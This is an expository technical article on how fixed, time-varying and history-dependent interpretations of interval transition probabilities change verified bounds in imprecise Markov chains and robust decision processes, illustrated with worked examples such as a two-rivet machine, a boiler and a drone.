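# Stationarity assumptions in learned world models and the imprecise semantics they justify

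## What does it mean to assume that transition probabilities stay constant?

A world model describes how an environment moves from one state to another. When chance plays a part, the model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. People build such models for robots, warehouses, aircraft routes and communication networks. They seldom know the probabilities in advance, so they estimate them from records or experiments, and the result is a learned world model. A verifier, which may be a person or a program, then uses the model to compute a guaranteed bound on the probability of some event, such as the system ever reaching a harmful state.

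Much of this work assumes stationarity, meaning that the transition law, the rule that gives the probabilities, does not change over time. The assumption is easy to overlook because a table of transition probabilities doesn't show whether they will change. It matters most when the verifier has intervals instead of exact probabilities. A single interval can stand for one unknown number that never changes, a number that changes with time, or a number that depends on what has already happened, and the bound on harm can differ between these cases.

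### Markov chains, decision processes and credal sets

The simplest world model with chance in it is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each state $x$, a probability $T(x,y)$ of moving next to each state $y$. Its defining property is that the present state is all one needs: given where the process is now, its earlier path makes no difference to where it goes next. If $f$ assigns a number to every state, the expected value of $f$ one step after $x$ is

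$$Tf(x)=\sum_y T(x,y)\,f(y).$$

When $f$ is 1 on the harmful states and 0 elsewhere, $Tf(x)$ is the probability of harm at the next step. If $T$ is the same at every step, applying it $n$ times to $f$ gives the expected value of $f$ after $n$ steps.

A riveting machine, for example, may fault each time someone uses it. It starts in the state *ready*. Each use moves it to *fault* with probability $p$ or to *success* with probability $1-p$, and a reset then always returns it to *ready*. Each bracket needs two rivets and therefore two uses of the machine. The inspector notices a bracket with no rivets but tends to miss one with a single rivet, so the dangerous event is exactly one fault in two uses.

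A Markov decision process adds actions to a Markov chain. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over next states. The riveting machine becomes a decision process if the operator can run it slowly or at full speed, with a different fault probability for each. The operator's policy maps the path so far to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, because only chance determines what happens next. Checking a policy therefore means checking a Markov chain, and most questions about whether transition probabilities stay constant already arise without actions.

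Now suppose the machine faulted in 10 of its first 20 uses. The natural estimate of $p$ is 0.5, but with so few uses, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The modeller replaces the single distribution at *ready* with the set of all distributions that put a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 on *fault* and the rest on *success*. This is a credal set. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) reserves the term for sets that are closed and convex, meaning they include their boundary and every mixture of their members. The lower expectation of $f$ is its smallest expected value over the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are its smallest and largest probabilities over the set.

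Verification with credal sets takes the worst case. It can be pictured as a game in which an imaginary player, nature, picks the actual probabilities from the credal sets to make the harmful event as likely as possible. A bound that holds against nature's best choice holds for every environment that the sets allow. This description leaves open how often nature may pick and what it may look at before it does.

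### Not knowing a number, and a number that moves

An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 for a machine's fault probability can represent either ignorance or variation. In the first case, the probability has stayed the same since the factory adjusted the machine, perhaps at 0.35, and the interval is wide only because nobody has watched the machine for long. More uses would narrow it. In the second case, the probability is 0.2 in a cold workshop and 0.8 in a hot one, so watching the machine for longer would not narrow the interval to a single value.

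The vocabulary of decision theory does not quite separate these cases. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows the field's convention of using "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. Both machines are ambiguous in that sense, but the well-adjusted machine has a single unknown probability, while the machine in the draughty workshop has a new one every day.

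T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, explain that a modeller who assumes one fixed law governs the process is unsure only about that law's numerical values. Without this assumption, the modeller can also be unsure whether the law changes over time and whether the past matters beyond the present state. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from experience or simulation. Modelling nature as a player that chooses the transition probabilities only once assumes that the real environment is a Markov decision process that has the simulator's states and actions and differs only in its probabilities. This assumption can fail when the real environment contains variables that the model leaves out, and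 the environment then looks history-dependent to anyone who sees only the model's states.

Suppose the riveting machine's first fault cracks a bearing, and the crack makes later faults more likely. The model has no state for the crack, so after the reset the machine is *ready* again, but its fault probability now depends on whether it has faulted before.

### Other things that "stationary" can mean

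The word "stationary" also attaches to distributions and to policies, and neither use implies a constant transition law.

A distribution $\pi$ over states is stationary for a law $T$ if one step leaves it unchanged, $\pi T=\pi$. The law can be constant while the distribution over states keeps changing. In T'Joens and De Bock's simplest example, a chain with two states, $a$ and $b$, swaps state at every step with probability 1. If the chain starts in $a$, the probability of finding it in $b$ alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The distribution can also stay the same while the law changes. If a chain on the same two states starts in each with probability one half, and its law is "swap" on odd steps and "stay" on even steps, the distribution remains half and half.

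An imprecise Markov chain has credal sets in place of single distributions. Škulj calls such a chain stationary when the set of possible distributions over states is the same at each time. A chain that is stationary in this sense can still include processes whose transition probabilities change at every step.

Under a stationary policy, the operator chooses each action based only on the present state, regardless of the time or what happened earlier. An operator who always runs the machine at low speed is following a stationary policy, even when the weather changes the fault probability.

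### Three sets of processes from the same intervals

Let $\mathcal{T}_x$ be the credal set for state $x$. A process $P$ is a complete specification: for every time $k$ and every path $x_1,\dots,x_k$ up to that time, it gives a distribution for the next state. The widest family asks only that each of these distributions come from the right credal set:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{history}}=\{P:\ P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)\in\mathcal{T}_{x_k}\ \text{for every } k \text{ and every path}\}.$$

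These transition probabilities are history-dependent, which means they may change at each step and may depend on everything that has happened so far. In Wang and colleagues' formulation of a decision process, that history includes the action the controller has just taken.

Time-varying probabilities take away nature's memory. It may still pick anew at each step, but it sees only the time and the present state, so that one matrix $T_k$ describes each step:

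$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{time}}=\{P\in\mathcal{P}_{\text{history}}:\ P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)=T_k(x_k,\cdot)\}.$$

Fixed probabilities are what remains when nature must pick one matrix at the start and keep it:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{fixed}}=\{P\in\mathcal{P}_{\text{time}}:\ T_1=T_2=T_3=\cdots\}.$$

This is stationarity in the exact sense. The modeller does not know the transition law, but there is one, and it does not change.

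The sets are nested, $\mathcal{P}_{\text{fixed}}\subseteq\mathcal{P}_{\text{time}}\subseteq\mathcal{P}_{\text{history}}$, and the nesting orders the bounds. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so for any event

$$\overline{P}_{\text{fixed}}\le\overline{P}_{\text{time}}\le\overline{P}_{\text{history}},$$

and the lower probabilities run the other way. A bound for history-dependent probabilities is thus also valid for a machine whose law happens to be constant, though it may be looser than it needs to be. The converse fails: a bound for fixed probabilities covers constant laws and promises nothing about the rest.

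T'Joens and De Bock trace a different argument for using the largest set to the statistician Peter Walley. On Walley's reading, a credal set can record a person's beliefs about the next state without being a range around some true probability. Requiring the set to depend only on $x_k$ means that those beliefs are based only on the present state. Such a person has not asserted that a true law exists, and so has not asserted that it is constant.

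### Two uses, exactly one fault

The riveting machine shows how far apart the bounds can be. Its fault probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, each bracket requires two uses of the machine, and the event is exactly one fault in those two uses.

With fixed probabilities both uses have the same $p$. One fault can come first or second, so the probability is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

The value of $2p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.50 when $p=0.5$ and falls to $2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32$ at both ends of the interval, $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$, so the bounds are [0.32, 0.50].

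With time-varying probabilities the first use has fault probability $p_1$ and the second $p_2$, and the event has probability

$$p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2.$$

This expression is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur where each probability is either 0.2 or 0.8. If both are 0.2, or both 0.8, the result is 0.32 as before. If one is 0.2 and the other 0.8, it is $0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.8=0.68$, so the bounds are [0.32, 0.68]. A workshop that is cold in the morning and hot in the afternoon reaches the upper bound if the operator sets one rivet before lunch and the other after.

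With history-dependent probabilities the second use can have a fault probability $q_F$ if the first use faulted and $q_S$ if it succeeded:

$$p_1(1-q_F)+(1-p_1)\,q_S.$$

Nature maximises this with $q_F=0.2$ and $q_S=0.8$, which gives $0.8p_1+0.8(1-p_1)=0.80$ for any $p_1$. It minimises it with $q_F=0.8$ and $q_S=0.2$, which gives 0.20, so the bounds are [0.20, 0.80].

Both extremes can arise without malice. If a machine faults with probability 0.2 until its first fault cracks the bearing and raises the probability to 0.8, the probability of exactly one fault is $0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.20$. If it instead faults with probability 0.8 until a mechanic responds to the first fault and lowers the probability to 0.2, the probability of exactly one fault is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.8=0.80$. Good maintenance is the worst case here because it makes a second fault less likely and so leaves more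 brackets with a single rivet.

If the workshop's safety rule allows a probability of at most 0.6, then with the same data from 20 uses, the machine passes under fixed probabilities and fails under the other two.

Assuming that transition probabilities stay constant can also change which plan a controller should choose. Lecture slides from PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, compare two plans for reaching a goal in exactly two steps. The first plan succeeds with a known probability of 0.2. The second succeeds if a chance event happens at the first step but not at the second, and the event's probability lies in [0.4, 0.6]. If that probability is the same at both steps, the second plan's worst-case probability of success is $0.4\times(1-0.4)=0.24$, so the second plan is better. If it can change between the steps, the worst case is $0.4\times(1-0.6)=0.16$, so the first plan is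 better.

### The same three sets under other names

Researchers in imprecise probability, robust decision making and verification all use these sets but name them differently. In imprecise probability, the names usually describe kinds of independence. *Robust Dynamic Programming* by Iyengar (2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) supplied the vocabulary for robust decision processes, the branch of operations research that plans against uncertain transition probabilities. Writers on verification have mostly borrowed this vocabulary.

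| Semantics | Imprecise probability | Robust decision processes | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | repetition independence; sensitivity analysis | static in Iyengar; stationary or time-stationary in Nilim and El Ghaoui; time-homogeneous in Wang and colleagues | static |
| Time-varying | complete independence; strong independence | time-varying in Nilim and El Ghaoui; Markov in Wang and colleagues | dynamic in Suilen and colleagues |
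| History-dependent | epistemic irrelevance | dynamic in Iyengar; history-dependent in Wang and colleagues | dynamic in PRISM's slides |

The term "dynamic uncertainty" is used with two meanings. Suilen and colleagues use "dynamic" for a memoryless nature that can choose again at every step, and they attribute that usage to Iyengar. However, the formulas in Iyengar's 2002 report attach a separate choice to each history, and the PRISM slides likewise let the environment's choice depend on the entire path. Both meanings give the same bound for many questions, but the upper bound on the probability of exactly one fault in two uses is 0.68 if nature is memoryless and 0.80 if its choices can depend on history. A certificate that mentions only "dynamic uncertainty" therefore doesn't specify which meaning it assumes.

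"Strong independence" also has two meanings, but the difference causes less trouble. Škulj uses the term for the set of processes with time-varying probabilities, as defined above. T'Joens and De Bock use it for that set together with all mixtures of its members, and they think this larger set lacks a clear meaning. Both sets give the same bounds on expectations, because the expectation under a mixture cannot fall outside the range of expectations under the processes being mixed.

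### Rectangular sets and the backward calculation

In all three definitions, each state has its own credal set, and nature may combine any member of one with any member of another. A set of transition laws is rectangular if the choice for one state and action does not restrict the choice for another. In imprecise probability, the same condition is called separately specified rows.

What we know about a system often violates rectangularity across state-action pairs, which requires that nature can choose the transition probabilities for each pair independently. Suppose a machine faults with some probability $x$ between 0.1 and 0.4 when used slowly, and with probability $2x$ when used fast. Nature can't choose these two probabilities independently, so the set is not rectangular across state-action pairs, although it may still be rectangular across states. Both terms come from the survey by Suilen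 and colleagues, which has an example with these numbers. Wang and colleagues give the case of a warehouse in which nature picks the customers' demand. If nature could pick demand separately for each order size, it would make demand low whenever the manager had ordered a lot and high whenever the manager had ordered little. Customers who do not know the order size cannot adjust their demand to it in this way.

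Iyengar gives a sharper example, based on Daniel Ellsberg's work on choice under ambiguity. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, says first whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third. But the number of blue balls affects both the chance that the ball is not green and the chance that a ball which is not green is red. Suppose the urn holds between 15 and 45 blue balls. A rectangular model allows this number to differ between the two stages. With 45 blue balls at the first stage and 15 at the second, the chance of red becomes $\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\approx0.56$. The opposite choice gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac25=0.20$. The model therefore gives a wide interval for a probability that is known exactly, because it in effect allows the urn to be swapped for a different one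 halfway through the draw.

The urn also shows why it is easy to confuse freedom between states with freedom over time. Iyengar defines rectangularity to mean that nature's choice at one moment does not limit its later choices. Wang and colleagues note that the term has since shifted towards constraints on states and actions. In this later sense, which is the one defined above, a law can be fixed and still come from a rectangular set, because nature can choose every row freely once and then keep them all.

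Verifiers like rectangular sets because they make the worst case easy to compute. The tool is the lower transition operator, which takes a function $f$ on the states and returns, for each state, the smallest expected value of $f$ one step later:

$$\underline{T}f(x)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{T}_x}\sum_y q(y)\,f(y).$$

The upper transition operator $\overline{T}$ is defined with a maximum in place of the minimum. Since $\overline{T}f=-\underline{T}(-f)$, any method for computing one operator can also compute the other. The minimum is easy to compute when the transition probabilities are given as intervals. Suilen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to states in increasing order of $f$, up to each state's upper limit, until none is left.

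To bound $f$ after $n$ steps, the verifier works backwards from the end. One step before the end, if the process is in state $x$, the expected value of $f$ is at least $\underline{T}f(x)$, however the process got there. Because the set is rectangular, nature can reach this minimum at every state with a single matrix. Two steps before the end, the same reasoning applies with $\underline{T}f$ in the place of $f$, which gives $\underline{T}(\underline{T}f)(x)$. After $n$ rounds,

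$$\underline{E}\big[f(X_{n+1})\mid X_1=x\big]=\underline{T}^{\,n}f(x).$$

Each round minimises a different function, so the matrix that achieves the minimum may differ from one round to the next, and the calculation no longer holds the transition probabilities constant. The formula is exact for time-varying and for history-dependent probabilities. For fixed probabilities it gives a valid bound that may be too cautious, and T'Joens and De Bock report that no similar recursion seems to exist for that case. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019) point out in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* that bounds one step ahead are the same for the fixed set and for the history-dependent one, but bounds two or more steps ahead may differ.

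The operator works on functions of the final state, and the riveting machine always ends up *ready*, however many faults it has had. To use the backward calculation the verifier has to enlarge the state so that it counts faults. Let the states be 0, 1 and 2 faults so far, let each step be one use, and let $f$ be 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere. Working backwards from the second use:

$$\underline{T}f(0)=\min_p p=0.2,\qquad \underline{T}f(1)=\min_p(1-p)=0.2,$$

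$$\underline{T}^2f(0)=\min_p\big[p\times0.2+(1-p)\times0.2\big]=0.2.$$

The same steps with maxima give 0.8, so the calculation returns [0.20, 0.80]. This is the history-dependent answer, even though the transition probabilities now depend only on the present state. The two agree because the count makes information about the past part of that state.

Requiring fixed probabilities does not solve this. The enlarged model has separate rows for a machine with no faults, which faults with probability $p_0$, and a machine with one fault, which faults with probability $p_1$. The probability of exactly one fault is then $p_0(1-p_1)+(1-p_0)p_0$. Setting $p_0=0.8$ and $p_1=0.2$ gives 0.80 again, and swapping the two values gives 0.20, even though neither probability changes over time. To recover the bound of 0.50, the verifier must add the constraint $p_0=p_1$, which makes the set non-rectangular.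 The meaning of "constant" therefore depends on what the states record. Assuming a single constant probability of faulting from *ready* is stronger than assuming a separate constant probability for each fault count.

This also matters beyond small examples. As PRISM's slides explain, to check a requirement such as "visit zone 1 while avoiding zone 3, then go to zone 4", a verifier first turns it into a small automaton that tracks progress, then combines the automaton with the model. The combined states remember part of the past, just as the fault count does. The usual computation lets the environment use that memory to vary the transition probabilities, and the slides describe the result as a conservative bound on the static case that is often, but not always, unrealistic.

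### Where a verifier can assume constancy

A certificate for the riveting machine can depend on the transition probabilities staying constant during data collection, between data collection and deployment, and during deployment.

The estimate of 0.5 pooled 20 uses as if each had the same fault probability. PRISM's slides on learning intervals state this assumption explicitly, describing the true decision process that generates the samples as "fixed, but unknown". If ten of the uses were in a cold workshop and ten in a hot one, the pooled frequency estimates the average fault probability across the two, which may not be the fault probability on any actual day.

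Next, the machine moves from the test bench to the customer's floor. Its transition probabilities may be constant in each place but differ between the two. Wang and colleagues write that existing reinforcement learning techniques depend critically on the assumption that the training and deployment environments are the same. They call this assumption simplistic and list inaccurate simulators and shifts in the environment among the reasons it fails.

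The three semantics describe whether the law stays the same from one use to the next during deployment. Iyengar suggests looking at the time scale. In a road network, delays may have shifted by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so a model in which nature picks the law again is reasonable. A data network returns to the same node so quickly that conditions have little time to change, which makes a fixed law more plausible. By the same test, two rivets a few seconds apart probably share a fault probability, unless the first fault itself affects the machine, but two rivets on either side of a lunch break may not.

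A verifier can make one of these assumptions without the others. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui openly build confidence sets as if the transition probabilities were fixed, then solve the game against nature as if they could vary. Fixed probabilities make the sets much easier to build, but the resulting game seems hard to solve. Letting the probabilities vary over time makes the game solvable, but makes it difficult to estimate a meaningful set. The combined method safely overestimates the cost if the probabilities really are fixed, but its sets are no longer statistically justified if the probabilities vary. A verifier can also assume that the probabilities are constant in the machine at work without assuming it of any data. For example, a manufacturer's tolerance might guarantee that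 each machine leaves the factory with some constant fault probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and a verifier who trusts that guarantee can use the interval directly.

A more cautious semantics protects only against transition probabilities that vary within the assumed interval during deployment. Moving from fixed to history-dependent probabilities raises the riveting machine's upper bound from 0.50 to 0.80, but every bound in that range still depends on the fault probability staying between 0.2 and 0.8. If the customer's workshop is colder in the morning and hotter in the afternoon than the test bench was, and the fault probability goes from 0.05 at the first rivet to 0.95 at the second, exactly one fault occurs with probability $0.05\times0.05+0.95\times0.95\approx0.91$.

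## When does the assumption change the verified result?

The probability of exactly one fault in two uses is highest when nature makes a fault likely at one use and a success likely at the other. Suppose the inspector instead rejects any bracket with at least one fault. Nature then maximizes the probability of rejection by choosing a fault probability of 0.8 at both uses, whatever it can remember, and minimizes it by choosing 0.2 at both. The upper bound is therefore $1-0.2^2=0.96$ and the lower bound is $1-0.8^2=0.36$ under all three semantics. The expected number of faults also has the same bounds under all three, 0.4 and 1.6.

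A verifier doesn't always have to determine whether the probabilities stay constant. Being able to choose new probabilities each time a state is visited helps nature only if its best choice in that state differs between visits. Researchers have proved that, for several common verification questions, the best choice stays the same.

### Why one choice can be enough

Nature's best matrix can differ between rounds of the backward calculation, but the function being updated often converges if the calculation runs for long enough. Nature's best matrix then settles too, and nature can use that single matrix forever.

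The argument is shortest for discounted rewards, where each step counts $\gamma<1$ times as much as the step before. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, state the result, which they take from Iyengar. If the controller follows a stationary policy and the set is rectangular across state-action pairs, the worst constant law is as bad as the worst sequence of changing laws. To see why, fix the policy and let $r(x)$ be the reward in state $x$. When nature may pick again at every step, the worst-case total $v$ satisfies

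$$v(x)=r(x)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{T}_x}\sum_y q(y)\,v(y).$$

In each state some distribution attains this minimum, and rectangularity allows these distributions to form the rows of a single matrix $T^*$. Then $v=r+\gamma T^*v$. The total reward of a Markov chain with the constant law $T^*$ satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution because of discounting. Using $T^*$ forever is therefore already the worst case.

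Safety questions are more often about whether the system ever reaches a harmful set of states $A$. Krak and colleagues prove that the bounds on the probability of reaching $A$, and on the expected time to reach it, are the same for fixed and history-dependent probabilities. Time-varying probabilities are more general than fixed ones and less general than history-dependent ones, so they give the same bounds.

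The proof for the lower bound resembles the discounted one. It starts with a function $p_0$ that is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. Each round keeps $p_{n+1}=1$ on $A$ and sets $p_{n+1}(x)=\underline{T}p_n(x)$ everywhere else. The values rise from round to round and converge to a limit $p$, the lowest hitting probability achievable when the transition probabilities can be chosen again at every step. As in the discounted case, there is a single matrix $T^*$ that attains the minimum in every state at the limit. Without discounting, the equation for the constant chain $T^*$ can have several solutions, but the chain's true hitting probability is always the smallest non-negative one. Since $p$ is a solution, the constant chain's probability is at most $p$. It can't be lower, because $p$ is the lowest that any choice of probabilities can achieve.

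The upper bound takes more work, because a matrix that attains the maximum might keep the process in $x$ forever, which satisfies $p(x)=p(x)$ for any value of $p(x)$ but never causes harm. Krak and colleagues handle this case with a longer argument, and they note that there may be no single constant chain that reaches the upper bound exactly. Suppose $\varepsilon$ can take any value between 0 and ½, and each step leads to harm with probability $\varepsilon$, to permanent safety with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and otherwise back to the same state. For $\varepsilon>0$, the chance of ever reaching harm is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but at $\varepsilon=0$ the chance is 0. This doesn't happen with intervals, because it is enough to consider the finitely many corners of each credal set.

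T'Joens and De Bock extend the agreement to long-run averages, such as the expected fraction of time that a system spends in a degraded state. They require a group of states that the process can reach from anywhere, has a positive lower probability of reaching, and never leaves. The limits of the upper and lower expected averages are then the same for all three semantics and don't depend on where the process starts. The argument rests on the equation $f+\overline{T}h=h+\mu$, in which $f$ is the quantity to average, $h$ is some function on the states, and $\mu$ is a constant. If nature always uses a matrix that attains or nearly attains $\overline{T}h$, each step adds about $\mu$ to the expected total. The leftover $h$ is bounded, so it vanishes in the limit when the total is divided by the number of steps.

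Krak and colleagues require credal sets that include their boundary, and leaving out a single point can break the agreement. Suppose a sensor checks for a leak once an hour and detects it with probability $p$, which is known only to be greater than zero. If $p$ is constant, the sensor is certain to detect the leak eventually. If $p$ can change, it might be ¼ at the first check and halve at each later one. The chance that the sensor never detects the leak is then about 0.58. Starting from a smaller $p$ and halving it in the same way can bring that chance arbitrarily close to 1. Adding $p=0$ to the set restores the agreement, but only because the guaranteed chance of detection for a constant $p$ then also falls to zero.

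### Deadlines and set times

With a deadline, the backward calculation stops before the function has settled, and nature may want to behave differently when little time remains.

A crew can fire a boiler gently or hard. On a gently fired day it bursts with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs again the next day. On a hard-fired day it bursts with probability 0.5, and if it survives, the crew shuts it down for good. The credal set contains these two distributions and every mixture of them. With no deadline, the upper probability of a burst is 1 under all three semantics, because a boiler fired gently every day eventually bursts with probability 1. With a two-day deadline, if the probabilities can change between days, the worst case is gentle firing on the first day and hard firing on the second, which gives $0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$. If the same mixture must apply on both days, the worst one puts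 a weight of about 0.46 on hard firing and gives 0.54.

For an event at one set time, the gap can be larger. T'Joens and De Bock use a chain with two states, $a$ and $b$, in which $b$ always leads to $a$, while $a$ leads to $b$ with a probability $q$ that can take any value from 0 to 1. The chain starts in $b$, and the event is that it is in $b$ three steps later. If $q$ may change between steps, it can be 0 at the second step and 1 at the third, so the upper probability of the event is 1. If $q$ is constant, the probability is $(1-q)q$, which is at most ¼. For larger odd numbers of steps, the upper bound with constant $q$ is higher but never exceeds ½, while the bound with varying $q$ stays at 1.

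The long-run share of time in $b$ is at most ½ under every semantics, because each visit to $b$ forces a visit to $a$. T'Joens and De Bock point out that people often use the bound for a single distant time in place of a bound on the long-run average. In this chain, this gives an upper bound of 1 instead of ½. A verifier whose requirement is about average time in a bad state should therefore bound the average directly.

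When the number of steps is finite, "fixed" can mean fixed separately for each step or fixed across all steps. Planners with a finite horizon often give every time step its own copy of each state, so that "*ready* at the first use" and "*ready* at the second use" are different states. No copy occurs twice, so making nature commit to all its choices at the start does not change the bounds. But nature can still choose 0.2 for the first use and 0.8 for the second, so the probabilities can vary over time. Suilen and colleagues write that the difference between static and dynamic semantics matters only in models with cycles and an infinite horizon, which is true when each step has its own copy of every state. If "fixed" means one matrix for all times, two uses of a riveting machine are enough for the bounds to differ.

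### Properties that need a memory

Many requirements concern the order or number of events, and the gap between the semantics can grow with the length of the pattern. Suppose the harmful event is that the riveting machine never produces the same outcome twice in a row over ten uses. With a constant fault probability $p$, this event is most likely at $p=0.5$, where its probability is $2\times0.5^{10}\approx0.002$. If the fault probability can vary with time, it can switch between 0.8 and 0.2, which raises the maximum to about 0.107. If it can depend on history, each use after the first can have a 0.8 chance of differing from the previous one, which gives $0.8^9\approx0.134$. The interval for a single use is the same in all three cases, yet the largest bound is almost 70 times the smallest.

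The usual way to check such a property is to combine the model with an automaton, so that the requirement depends on which combined states the system reaches. The theorem on hitting probabilities is then easy to misinterpret. In the combined model for two rivets, "exactly one fault" is a hitting event, so the theorem applies and all three semantics give the same upper bound. That bound is the 0.80 found earlier by counting faults, not 0.50, because the theorem compares laws that are constant for each combined state, not for the machine itself.

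This bound is merely too cautious for a machine that really is constant, but misreading the theorem can also lead to a bound that is dangerously low. An engineer might try every constant $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, find a maximum of 0.50, and cite the theorem to argue that constancy doesn't matter for reachability. The resulting certificate would give a bound of 0.50 for a changing machine whose true probability can be as high as 0.80.

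In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) build their combined model in the usual way. The intervals depend only on the original state, but nature may choose a different distribution within them for each automaton state. This doesn't affect their result, because they already let nature's choice depend on the whole path and the current action. But a verifier who means to assume a constant law inadvertently drops that assumption by using their construction.

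The main result concerns intervals whose lower end is zero. A model is stable if every transition either has a positive lower bound or is impossible. Nature can then make a transition rare but can't remove it, so the same things happen with probability zero or one as in an ordinary decision process. In an unstable model, nature can set a possible transition's probability to zero. Verification then becomes a game against nature and requires a more restricted kind of automaton, which must be able to resolve its own choices from the past alone.

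Whether the interval includes zero also affects how much the constancy assumption matters. Consider the event that the riveting machine faults exactly once in an unlimited life, with a fault probability in [0, 0.8]. If the fault probability is constant, the event has probability 0, because the machine either never faults or keeps faulting. If it can vary with time, nature can set it to 0.8 for the first use and 0 afterwards, which gives the event probability 0.8. If it can depend on history, nature can keep it at 0.8 until the first fault and then set it to 0, which makes the event certain. Raising the lower end of the interval from 0 to 0.1 makes the event's probability 0 under all three semantics, since the machine then keeps faulting whatever nature does.

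The assumption can still change the verified result when an interval's lower end is positive. For the machine with two rivets, the interval [0.2, 0.8] is stable, but the upper bounds still range from 0.50 to 0.80. Stability determines which events are certain or impossible, but exact probabilities can still depend on whether nature may choose separately for each combined state.

### Reasoning backwards from an observation

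A verifier may also infer an earlier state from later evidence, for example to diagnose a fault. The difference between time-varying and history-dependent probabilities can matter a great deal in such inferences, even in a chain without an automaton.

De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, give a small example that fits the riveting machine. Suppose the first use is known to fault with probability 0.5, and nobody looks at the result. The machine resets to *ready*, and the second use faults. How likely is it that the first use faulted too? If the second fault probability depends only on the time and the present state, then the second fault carries no information about the first, and the answer is still 0.5. If it can depend on history, it might be 0.2 after a fault and 0.8 after a success, and Bayes' rule gives

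$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=0.2.$$

The opposite dependence gives 0.8. Seeing the second result widens a precise probability of 0.5 to the interval [0.2, 0.8], an effect statisticians call dilation.

De Cooman and colleagues also measured the effect on longer chains, using 5 to 100 two-valued variables with random credal sets. They observed only the last variable and computed bounds on the first, once under strong independence, which gives the bounds for time-varying probabilities, and once under epistemic irrelevance, which allows dependence on history. Averaged over 200 runs, the intervals were about 0.3 wider under epistemic irrelevance, and beyond ten variables the difference hardly changed with length. The difference was similar for chains of fewer than seven three-valued variables.

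A figure of 0.3 is large for a probability. The paper warns that epistemic irrelevance may be a crude approximation to strong independence, although it is safe and, with the paper's algorithm, quick to compute. But the figure is an average over random models, and it applies only to reasoning backwards. For forward questions, where the evidence comes before the variable of interest, the two assumptions give identical intervals. The experiment also didn't include chains with a constant law, so it doesn't measure how much a verifier would gain by assuming one.

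### One number behind several states

A constant law can provide more information than the fact that nothing changes over time. The same physical quantity often sets the probabilities in many states, and knowing that these states share it tightens the bounds even if the system never visits any state twice.

Suppose a drone flies through two gates. At each gate, a gust comes from the west with probability $w$ and otherwise from the east, where $w$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The drone crashes only if a west gust at the first gate is followed by an east gust at the second. If $w$ is the same at both gates, the probability of a crash is $w(1-w)$, which is at most 0.25. A rectangular model gives each gate its own $w$, which can be 0.8 at the first and 0.2 at the second, so the upper bound rises to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. Requiring each gate's $w$ to stay constant over time wouldn't lower this bound,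 because the drone passes each gate only once. To get the bound of 0.25, the verifier has to state that the two gates share a parameter.

Such a statement, however, makes the set non-rectangular, and the backward calculation is then no longer exact. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that, in general, only sets that are rectangular across states or across state-action pairs allow a verifier to find the worst case by solving a fixed-point equation like the one for discounted rewards above.

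Some other sets also work if the reward for a step doesn't depend on the next state. In one of them, every row of the transition matrix is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, which nature chooses independently. Researchers introduced this kind of set because rectangular models seemed too pessimistic. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, for a given policy, it gives the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the shared structure doesn't affect that value. They also announce that whenever the fixed-point method works for evaluating policies, an adversary who must keep its choice does as well as one who may change it.

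If assuming a constant law would improve a discounted value, the standard fixed-point method can't be used to find the improvement, at least not on the same states. The verifier has to optimise over the shared parameters directly. For the drone this means maximising $w(1-w)$, which is easy to do by hand, but the problem is much harder with dozens of shared parameters and thousands of states.

### Controllers that learn

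The agreement for discounted rewards was based on the assumption that the controller follows a stationary policy and so doesn't learn from what happens. A controller that learns can do better if the world stays constant.

For example, a controller might have two tries to press the working button on a panel with two buttons, exactly one of which works at a time. If the working button stays the same, the controller can press the left button and then, if that fails, the right one, so it always succeeds. If nature picks the working button again before each try without seeing the press, the first failure reveals nothing about the second try. The controller's best plan is then to press at random, which succeeds with probability $1-0.5^2=0.75$. If nature picks after seeing each press, it can always make the other button the working one, and the controller succeeds with probability 0.

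Without memory, a controller's best policy is again to press at random, which succeeds with probability 0.75 whether the working button is fixed or nature secretly re-picks it. Memory raises this guarantee to 1, but only in the constant world.

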